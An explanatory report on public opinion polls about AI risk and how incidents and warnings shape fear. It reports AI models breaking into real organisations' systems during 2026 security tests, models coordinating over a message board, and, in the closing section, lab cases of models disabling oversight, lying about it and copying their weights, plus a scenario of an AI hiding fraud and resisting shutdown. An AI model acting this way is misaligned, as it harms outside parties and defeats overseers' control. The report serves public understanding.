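The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) reports that its pollster found voters leaned towards seeing economic disruption as a greater worry than AI falling out of human control. Concern about personal control may also explain some of these answers. FAI's commentary gives no percentages for this question, so the size of the lead is unknown. The table classifies the main questions by the kind of control they measure.

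| Poll, 2026 | Question | Result | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned | Unspecified |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Humans using AI to do harm, or autonomous agents | 52% humans, 33% agents | Misuse against technical control |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Trust in leaders of AI companies | 74% little or none | Institutional (companies) |
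| Politico, September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate | Unspecified |
| CBS News, September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried | Technical |
| AP-NORC, September | Importance of government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important | Technical and institutional |
| AP-NORC, September | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast | None directly |
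| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Confidence in government to regulate AI | 67% little or none | Institutional (government) |
| FAI, July | Economic disruption, or AI falling out of human control | Voters leaned towards disruption | Partly personal against technical |

### Rating one fear or choosing between two

Loss of technical control looks like a majority fear in the CBS poll and a minority one in Quinnipiac's, probably because people could tell CBS they worried about both misuse and autonomous AI but had to pick one for Quinnipiac. If everyone in a town rated their fear of misuse at 9 out of 10 and their fear of autonomous AI at 8, they would all say they worried about autonomous AI when asked about each danger separately, but none would pick it when asked to choose between the two.

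The AP-NORC and FAI results differ in a similar way. AP-NORC's respondents could rate both human control and the protection of workers as extremely important, and they gave the two about equal importance. FAI's voters had to choose, and more of them chose the economic worry. The comparison is not a strict test, since AP-NORC asked adults what the government should prioritise and FAI asked voters what worried them.

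Ratings are better for finding out how many people have a fear at all, so a politician deciding whether voters would object to a law on autonomous agents needs them. Choices are better for finding out which fear is greater, and would be more useful to a politician who has time for only one AI bill. When asked to choose in these two polls, people put loss of technical control behind both misuse and economic disruption.

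### How wording changes the result

Estimates of how many Americans fear that AI will end humanity range from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending on how strong a claim respondents have to accept. The table lists four results from 2026 in order.

| Poll | Respondents counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Say it is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
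| YouGov | Are concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| Politico, September | See at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Are concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

It is easy to be concerned about something that "could potentially threaten" survival, because the threat need not succeed. YouGov asked about a technology that "will cause" the end of the human race, and didn't name AI. The samples also differ, since The Argument, an online magazine, polled registered voters. It polled them before the autumn warnings, so some of the gap between 27% and 73% could reflect a real change in opinion, but no one can tell how much from these four polls.

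Being concerned about a risk is also different from thinking it likely. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of ending humanity might reasonably be very concerned, because the loss would be total. That person would be among Quinnipiac's 73% but not Politico's 63%.

Naming a cause can make a disaster seem more worrying. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine possible causes, and 46% were concerned about AI and 66% about nuclear weapons. Since 17% were unconcerned about all nine, about 83% were concerned about at least one, nearly twice the share who were concerned before any cause was named.

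Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about AI ending the human race should also be concerned about the human race ending. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to judge a specific scenario more likely than a general one that includes it. Nuclear war is easier to picture than "the end of the human race" on its own. Some respondents may also have been thinking about the deaths a nuclear war would cause, whether or not anyone survived.

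This is further evidence that naming AI in a poll raises concern about it. AI's rank among the named causes is more informative than its percentage alone. In 2023 it ranked fifth of nine, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, and ahead of an act of God (42%) and an asteroid impact (37%).

The same survey found that some changes in how the question was asked made little difference. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults about AI ending the human race just after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which critics suspected had primed people to worry. When YouGov moved the question ahead of any mention of those risks and first let people say that such an outcome was impossible, the share who were concerned stayed at 46%.

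YouGov also randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the argument of technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% with arguments from both sides. About 330 people saw each version, so differences of up to about seven points could easily be due to chance, and the test can rule out only large effects.

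The answer choices in a poll probably affect its results more than the arguments that accompany the question. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, and 48% chose a pause while 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac also let respondents choose to slow down, and only 30% wanted to stop. Presumably, many people who would rather slow AI down than stop it choose a pause when the only alternative is continuing.

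A middle option has a similar effect on questions about harm. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% expected more harm, 9% expected more good, and 52% chose equal harm and good. Gallup asked about society rather than daily life, which may also have affected the answers, but Quinnipiac's lack of a middle option probably explains most of the difference.

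People are also less willing to put safety first when the question mentions falling behind other countries. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14% chose innovation. In the Politico poll, only 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI to make systems safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep its lead. The two results came within about two weeks of each other, so a change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the difference.

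### Concern and salience

Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues. AI's salience was low when The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

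By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two priorities. Another 4% or so put AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely, perhaps because of jobs, data centres or their children's schoolwork. These small figures are approximate because of rounding, but most voters who prioritised AI seem to have had something other than extinction in mind.

"Don't care" is a harsh reading of the result. A voter with two choices may name the cost of living and health care because those problems are already hurting their family and politicians have some idea what to do about them. Others may have agreed that extinction was likely without having thought about it before or expecting it soon. Voters who believe, like the truck driver, that nobody can influence what happens also have little reason to choose AI.

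A politician could misread the 27% as a large bloc of voters ready to act on their fear. FAI's pollster also found that voters' top worries were more practical. They worried most about whether people could trust and rely on AI models, then about job displacement.

### The trend since 2021

Pew has the longest regular series on general feelings about AI. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table gives the figures from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), whose latest round surveyed 3,488 adults.

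| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew's 2021 question referred instead to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. These mild examples might have kept concern down, but the share who were more concerned than excited rose by only one point when Pew dropped them in 2022. The 14-point jump came in the first half of 2023 or shortly after, with the wording unchanged. ChatGPT had launched just before the December 2022 survey, so most of the public's early experience of it came between that survey and the next.

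Since then the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, although AI has become far more capable and many more people use it. The series ends in June 2026, so it can't show whether the autumn warnings had any effect. It also doesn't measure any of the three kinds of control. A person could be more concerned than excited because of deepfakes, electricity bills or a sense that everything is changing too quickly.

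Opinion on particular issues can change even when the average is flat. Pew found that the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose faster, from 49% in February–March 2026 to 61% in June–July, while the share who expected AI's overall effect on the country to be negative did not change significantly. Opinion on data centres may move faster than opinion on AI in general because a data centre is a specific project that residents can try to block.

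Gallup's results have changed more than Pew's. The share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, nearly back to its 2023 level.

A few comparisons extend into the autumn and show surprisingly little change in opinion. In a February Pew survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in late September. However, 16% of Pew's respondents chose a "not sure" option, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of three views on pace, so the comparison could hide a small shift. Quinnipiac's figures on whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life had also changed little since March. Neither question is about survival or loss of control, where the warnings might be expected to have had more effect.

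### Differences by party, age and country

Democrats and Republicans agree more about human control of AI than about its pace. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. The two groups were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain. They differed more on what to do. Among Harris voters, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue, while Trump voters were almost evenly split (44% and 40%).

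Part of the gap between liberals and conservatives in concern about extinction appears to be new. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the shares were 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. Among all US adults, 46% were concerned in April 2023 and 43% in a November 2023 poll of 1,989 people by YouGov (2023). Liberals may now associate concern about AI with opposition to Trump, because he has dismissed warnings about extinction and opposed slowing AI down. They may also have paid more attention to the warnings.

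Politics seemed to matter less in a study by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that researches reasoning and behaviour. In October 2025, it had people rate 16 concerns about AI separately. Political views had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, and a model that included demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the differences between people. Averaging 16 concerns could hide a political divide over one of them, such as extinction. Two groups can also differ by 10 points while most of the variation lies within each group.

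Young adults are more negative about AI than older ones, even though they use it more. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The share who had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% over the past year. In the Annenberg survey, 47% of under-30s expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. The two groups were much closer on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI (74% and 70% said it had).

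YouGov found an even larger age gap on extinction in 2023, when 60% of under-30s and 30% of people aged 65 and over were concerned that AI would end the human race. But the gap was just as wide for extinction in general (62% and 29%). Young people's greater fear of AI may therefore partly reflect a darker view of humanity's prospects, though they were no more concerned than older people about nuclear weapons or world war.

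In the same poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Heavy users in Annenberg's poll, however, were less negative than non-users about AI's effect on the country. Both findings can be true. Frequent users in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, were early adopters and probably younger than average. A person can also expect AI to benefit the country over the next ten years while fearing that it will eventually end humanity.

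Like Americans, most Britons want AI regulated. *UK Compass*, from a communications agency, found that 85% of the British public wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10% were confident in voluntary industry guidelines. The agency also made people choose between safety and economic opportunity on six policies. They favoured regulation by between three to one and seven to one on four of these, including independent oversight of AI, and were almost evenly split on digital identity and access to National Health Service data. These questions were about institutional control and did not measure how many Britons fear that AI systems will escape human control.

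## How incidents, warnings and messages change public fear

Few people have been in an accident involving AI, so most learn about its dangers from news reports, conversations and statements by the people who build it. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and five colleagues proposed a framework for how this second-hand information changes public concern. They wanted to know why some hazards that experts consider minor cause widespread alarm, while others that experts consider serious, such as radon gas in homes, attract little attention. They called the process social amplification, although it can also reduce concern.

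### How a small accident can cause a large reaction

The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a leaked document or a new study. The signal is what people conclude from it about how dangerous the technology is and how well anyone understands it. People learn little about trains from a crash that kills 50 passengers, but the signal from a much smaller accident in an unfamiliar system may be far stronger, because it can suggest that worse is coming.

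Most people hear about an incident or warning from journalists, scientists, government agencies, campaigners or friends. Each can repeat the story, ignore it, stress its most frightening detail or add an interpretation. Kasperson and colleagues expected concern to grow as coverage became more extensive and dramatic, and as experts disagreed more openly. In the last step, people may stop buying a product, protest or demand new laws, and these secondary effects can spread to other companies and even to other technologies.

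The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania went through all of these steps. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from a reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Nobody died, and the government later estimated that people nearby had received less radiation, on average, than from a chest X-ray.

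The Three Mile Island accident was minor when judged by deaths. But trained operators had not understood what was happening inside the reactor, which suggested that the industry had not mastered its technology. In the first days, the company and government officials gave conflicting accounts, which reporters passed on to the public. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, was already in cinemas. On the third day, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left.

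Slovic's *Perception of risk* lists secondary effects of the Three Mile Island accident, including heavy losses for the plant's owner, stricter regulation, stronger opposition to nuclear power, and possibly more suspicion of other complex technologies such as genetic engineering. The accident does not explain all of the nuclear industry's later decline, because US utilities had begun cancelling reactors several years earlier.

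The main criticism of the framework is that it is hard to falsify. After an accident, a researcher can say that the channels amplified concern if it rises, reduced it if it falls, or had effects that cancelled out if it stays the same. Some of the framework's proponents later accepted that it may be too general to disprove outright. Critics also objected that "amplification" implies a true level of risk that the public exaggerates. Experts disagree widely about the level of risk from AI, so a public reaction that looks exaggerated may turn out to be about right.

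Narrower claims within the framework are easier to test. In 1992, Renn and colleagues compared 128 hazard events and found that the number of people exposed to a hazard influenced public reactions more than the number injured or killed. This suggests that an AI incident could cause a large reaction without hurting anyone.

### AI models in other organisations' computers

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a company asks a model to attack a made-up target to find out how dangerous its skills are. OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world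 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Anthropic's Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations.

Similar reports followed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August. Meta reported an incident the next day. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, according to a report quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026).

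The incidents had different causes. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explains that OpenAI's agent reached the internet by finding and using an unknown software flaw, while configuration errors had given the models at Anthropic and Meta internet access. An outsider might reasonably see the OpenAI case as a failure to contain a model and the other two as failures to restrict access in the first place.

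Anthropic's judgment of its own incidents became harsher. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make a model behave as its makers intend. It thought the models had mostly believed the test instructions, which said they were in a simulation without internet access. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation, added a fourth incident, and concluded that the models had been biased towards dismissing evidence that their targets were real and reckless in pursuing their tasks.

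The same assessment found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between models, and no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic considered the behaviour serious but unlikely in ordinary use. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, although METR, an independent AI evaluator, has agreed to investigate. AI researchers rely on threat models to judge whether such behaviour could lead to a lasting loss of control, but the public could see the news as a warning sign without one.

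People could interpret the disclosures in several ways. Some might conclude that nobody can contain these systems, which is a fear about technical control. Others might blame careless companies, which is closer to a fear about institutional control. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raised the possibility that the disclosures were partly marketing, and one of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting of three break-ins to OpenAI's one. Still others might be reassured that the companies looked for problems, found them and reported them.

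News coverage affects how people interpret an incident. The headline of a US public radio interview, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026), described a mistake in a test. The host, however, told listeners that AI had "once again been caught breaking into other people's computers", as if it were a repeat offender.

The parallel with Three Mile Island is fairly close. In both cases, the known damage was small, but the people in charge had not understood what their systems were doing. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later discovered that its models had been using an internal message board to help each other. Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation, just as officials in Pennsylvania had contradicted one another.

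At least one secondary effect is well documented. Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Political effects are harder to establish. According to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026), six AI companies signed an accord with the White House in October, and the November midterm elections favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. Both events came after the incidents, but the headlines do not show that the incidents caused either.

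### A resignation and the September polls

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that they were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger has put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%.

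The warning spread quickly. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, a personal newsletter, says the post had 104 million views within about a day and the *Wall Street Journal* covered it within hours. The view count is uncertain, and a view on X does not necessarily mean that anyone read the post. PBS News Hour covered the story on national television the next day in *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026).

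Coxon's warning may have been unusually persuasive because he gave up a job to make it. People who suspect AI companies of exaggerating their products' power to impress investors would have less reason to suspect someone who had just quit. Hubinger's reply also meant that the warning was not weakened by a denial from Coxon's employer, as alarming claims often are.

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults on 17–20 September. They found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin for the change is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the 3-point rise could easily be due to chance.

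In the same poll, about seven in ten respondents had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, and 73% thought the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. This fits the view that the summer's incidents showed carelessness by AI companies, but respondents may have been thinking of job losses or harm to children. In the same week, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Party loyalty may have affected how people reacted to the news, as it seems to have affected their confidence in AI.

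### What the timing can show

The order of events can rule out some explanations. The table sets the main disclosures and warnings beside surveys taken around the same time.

| Date, 2026 | Event | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June–19 July | | Annenberg Public Policy Center interviews its panel |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its incident | |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents | |
| 5 August | Meta discloses an incident | |
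| August | | Reuters/Ipsos: 36% see a negative effect |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | |
| 13–15 September | | Politico poll on AI destroying humanity |
| 17–20 September | | Reuters/Ipsos: 39% see a negative effect |
| 24–28 September | | AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI |

Coxon's resignation can't have affected polls taken before 8 September, and some kinds of concern were rising well before then. On 29 July Semafor reported Gallup's finding that negative views of AI had increased over the past year. OpenAI's disclosure was too recent to explain much of that increase. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that concern was still rising among adults under 30, while among older people it had risen mainly before 2024.

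Fear of extinction had also begun to rise again before the summer's events. In April 2023, YouGov found 46% of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for a late-2024 survey with nearly the same wording. YouGov then found an increase during 2025. Some of the high level of fear in September 2026 may therefore continue that earlier trend.

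Timing alone also can't show which of several overlapping events changed public fear. The incidents, Coxon's warning and an election campaign all fell within a few months. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* also describes nationwide protests against data centres in July. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its survey to a week of warnings about AI, but the results would look the same if worry had been growing for other reasons.

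Interviewing the same people before and after an event gives better evidence, because a change in the results can't come from a change in who answered. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports on such a panel. Of its 1,320 respondents, 1,241 had also taken part in the previous round, and the interviews ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure. A later round with the same questions would show who had become more worried since then, but not whether the incidents, the resignation or something else was the cause.

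### Whether experts or disasters drive fear of AI

Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman applied the social amplification framework to AI in a 2020 article based on Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They found that posts linking AI with risk were mostly about existential risk, and that this theme became popular at the end of 2014. No disaster happened at that time, but well-known figures, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity. Neri and Cozman concluded that experts, rather than actual disasters, had driven the perception of AI risk.

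The term "expert" applies only loosely to some of these speakers. Hawking, for example, was not an AI researcher. There were also few AI incidents at the time to compete with expert warnings for public attention. Cars with automated driving systems had been involved in a few fatal crashes, but nothing had happened that resembled an AI agent escaping a test. Also, people who post about AI on Twitter are not a representative sample of the public.

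In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They sorted these into six categories. Harms to society came first, followed by legal harms and violations of rights, while existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. They could not analyse about three-quarters of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and missing pages, so the exact order could change with a fuller sample. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the press was mainly amplifying fears of extinction.

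Documented harm to particular people can attract more attention than an expert warning. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) supports this with Google search data. The paper was led by the Seismic Foundation, which aims to mobilise the public on AI risk. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a short statement on extinction that many leading researchers signed. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death. Searches for "AI regulation", which had stayed near zero through earlier warnings, also rose then. Trippenbach and colleagues treat these data as illustrative, and a search does not show that someone is afraid.

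Neri and Cozman's conclusion should therefore be limited to existential risk and loss of control, where it probably still holds in part. The 2026 incidents gave the public real events to react to, but most people heard about them because AI companies searched their own records, published the results and explained what the models had done. Without the companies' experts, several of the break-ins might have remained unknown even to their victims. The incidents also gave people who warned of losing control concrete examples to cite, so it may no longer make sense to treat warnings and incidents as rival causes.

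### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Some critics fear that warnings about AI ending humanity distract people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in 2025 with three online experiments on a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

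The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* found no evidence that extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms. Participants who read catastrophic headlines were more afraid of catastrophe than other participants, but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

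This is strong evidence against one version of the distraction argument, because the researchers randomly assigned what people read. The experiments can't settle another version, which concerns institutions. People can worry about both dangers at once, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a legislature has limited time to pass bills. Participants also read only a few headlines, which is much milder than weeks of coverage like that of September 2026.

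### Which messages people say would move them to act

People can fear extinction without doing anything about it. Trippenbach and colleagues studied action more directly in an October 2025 online survey of 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 short messages about AI to find out which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

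Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each person therefore saw each message about three times. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its votes for least compelling from its votes for most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 100 times, with 40 votes for most compelling and 15 for least, would score (40 − 15) ÷ 100, or 0.25.

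Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about existential risk had the lowest average. The messages about children were also the most consistent, and all three did well. One mental health message, a story about an AI therapist, was so unpopular that it pulled down the average for its theme. Three messages are a small sample of what anyone could write about a subject.

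The scores rank messages against each other and do not measure how persuasive each one is. Every question produces one vote for and one against, so some theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. The abstract overstates the result by describing existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group. In the detailed results, it ranks last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

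People do not always act on the message they choose. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the test may therefore produce fewer letters to Congress than expected from its score.

The paper is advocacy as well as research. Its four authors come from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and they argue that campaigners should lead with everyday harms. They consider extinction a real risk that needs strong policies, so they had no obvious wish to see it come last. But the result supports the strategy they recommend, so another team should repeat the test. The test also took place nine months before the first disclosures of 2026, and messages about losing control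 may seem less abstract now that models have broken into real companies.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction messages are weak: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth can make AI more capable, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. All three are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI.

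### What theories of fear and outrage predict

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed another explanation in 1992 for why frightening messages sometimes fail. In her model, people who receive a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they consider whether any response would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think they can do something try to reduce the danger, while those who think they can't try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting whoever raised it.

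For example, residents who hear only that a flooding river will reach their street may prefer to turn off the radio. If they also hear that sandbags will keep the water out and that the council is handing them out nearby, they have reason to go and collect some. The next table applies the model to invented messages about losing control of AI.

| Message | Without a workable response | With a workable response |
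|---|---|---|
| "AI agents occasionally exceed their instructions in tests." | People ignore it | People mostly ignore it |
| "AI agents could soon escape human control and kill millions." | People avoid the subject or deny the danger | People support or take the proposed action |

On this account, many warnings about AI are incomplete because they describe a threat without a convincing response. The Minnesota truck driver who felt powerless to control AI has heard about the threat but not about a response he believes in. Asking him to support a law on independent safety testing would help only if he thought the law would work and his support would matter. Most Americans have little confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and this low trust in institutional control may make warnings about technical control less effective.

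Research in other fields supports Witte's advice better than it supports the predicted backlash. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples from studies of fear appeals, covering more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages generally changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, and worked better when they told people what to do. The researchers found no conditions under which the messages backfired, which also counts against the claim that people simply reject reminders of death. But many of the studies concerned health, where people can reduce the danger by getting vaccinated or quitting smoking. Nobody can protect themselves from a loss of control over AI in that way, so the results may not apply to warnings about it.

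Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, considered the problem from the perspective of organisations facing an angry public. His formula is "risk = hazard + outrage". Hazard is the danger as a technical analyst would assess it, and outrage is everything else that upsets people about a risk. The two have no common unit, so the formula is more a slogan than a calculation. Sandman argues that they are barely correlated, so an organisation that responds to outrage with statistics about hazard fails to address what upset people.

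Many of Sandman's outrage factors also appear in the psychometric questionnaires. Others concern how people are treated, such as whether the process is fair and those in charge are trustworthy. Losing control of AI has most of these features. Other people would impose the danger, it could be irreversible, and many Americans distrust the companies responsible. Before 2026, the risk lacked some important features, such as a history of accidents. It still has few identifiable victims and does not seem to threaten children in particular. Messages about jobs and children did well in the message test, which fits Sandman's factors because they include personal stakes and effects on children.

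Sandman's approach suggests that blame matters as much as the size of the danger. A message that companies are risking people's lives without asking them, such as Coxon's phrase about gambling with lives, should cause more outrage than one that describes the same danger as a side effect of progress. The approach also predicts that a company will calm people more by admitting mistakes and giving outsiders real power over it than by repeating that its products are safe. Slovic's students responded this way to a citizens' board that could close a nuclear plant. Anthropic did something similar when it admitted that its first explanation was wrong and agreed to give METR access to its records and staff, but no poll shows whether this reduced outrage.

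Most of these predictions remain untested for loss of control. The message test compared themes and writing styles, but did not vary the size of the threat and the quality of the response separately. Researchers could test these separately by randomly assigning people to the four kinds of message in Witte's scheme, then counting how many write to a legislator and how many close the page. To test Sandman's predictions, they could describe one of the 2026 incidents to everyone and vary only whether the company replies with a reassurance, an apology, or an offer to let an independent body halt its tests.

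## How AI researchers think control could be lost

Researchers describe three main ways people could lose control of AI. A capable system could pursue goals its makers didn't intend and resist correction. People and institutions could hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Or competition could push developers to deploy systems that nobody can supervise.

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 commissioned a regular review of the evidence on these and other AI risks. More than 100 experts guided the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary for lawyers, the review treats loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control. It focuses on severe cases, where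 regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

A newer definition of lost control is easier to meet. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announces a brief by 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. Under the brief's definition, control is lost once people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. A company whose shutdown command works only nine times in ten has therefore lost control, though the loss is not severe if a second attempt succeeds at little cost.

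### A system that resists correction

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for AI systems to actively undermine human control. The systems must have the necessary capabilities, such as planning over long periods, deceiving people and keeping themselves running. They must have a tendency to use those capabilities against their operators. And people must deploy them with enough access and permission to do serious damage. An agent that manages a cloud company's servers could meet the last condition, but a chatbot that only answers questions about train times would not, however capable it is.

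An AI system might try to escape control because a person directs it to. More researchers worry about misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers or users intend. Misalignment can arise when developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

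A misaligned goal can lead an AI system to resist correction even if nobody trained it to protect itself. Suppose training has left an AI sales agent pursuing revenue by any means, including fraud. If its operators notice the fraud and retrain it, revenue will fall. A plan that maximises revenue may therefore include hiding the fraud from them.

In the full scenario, a developer trains a system that has such a goal but behaves well in tests because it can recognise them. Customers connect it to important services. The system then acts on its goal, obstructs attempts to stop it and keeps running somewhere its operators cannot reach.

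Laboratory studies have produced parts of this sequence. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. One model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. These set-ups were artificial, and the "at all costs" instruction pushed the models towards extreme behaviour. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models showing such behaviour usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and that agents could not yet work independently long enough to cause a severe loss of control.

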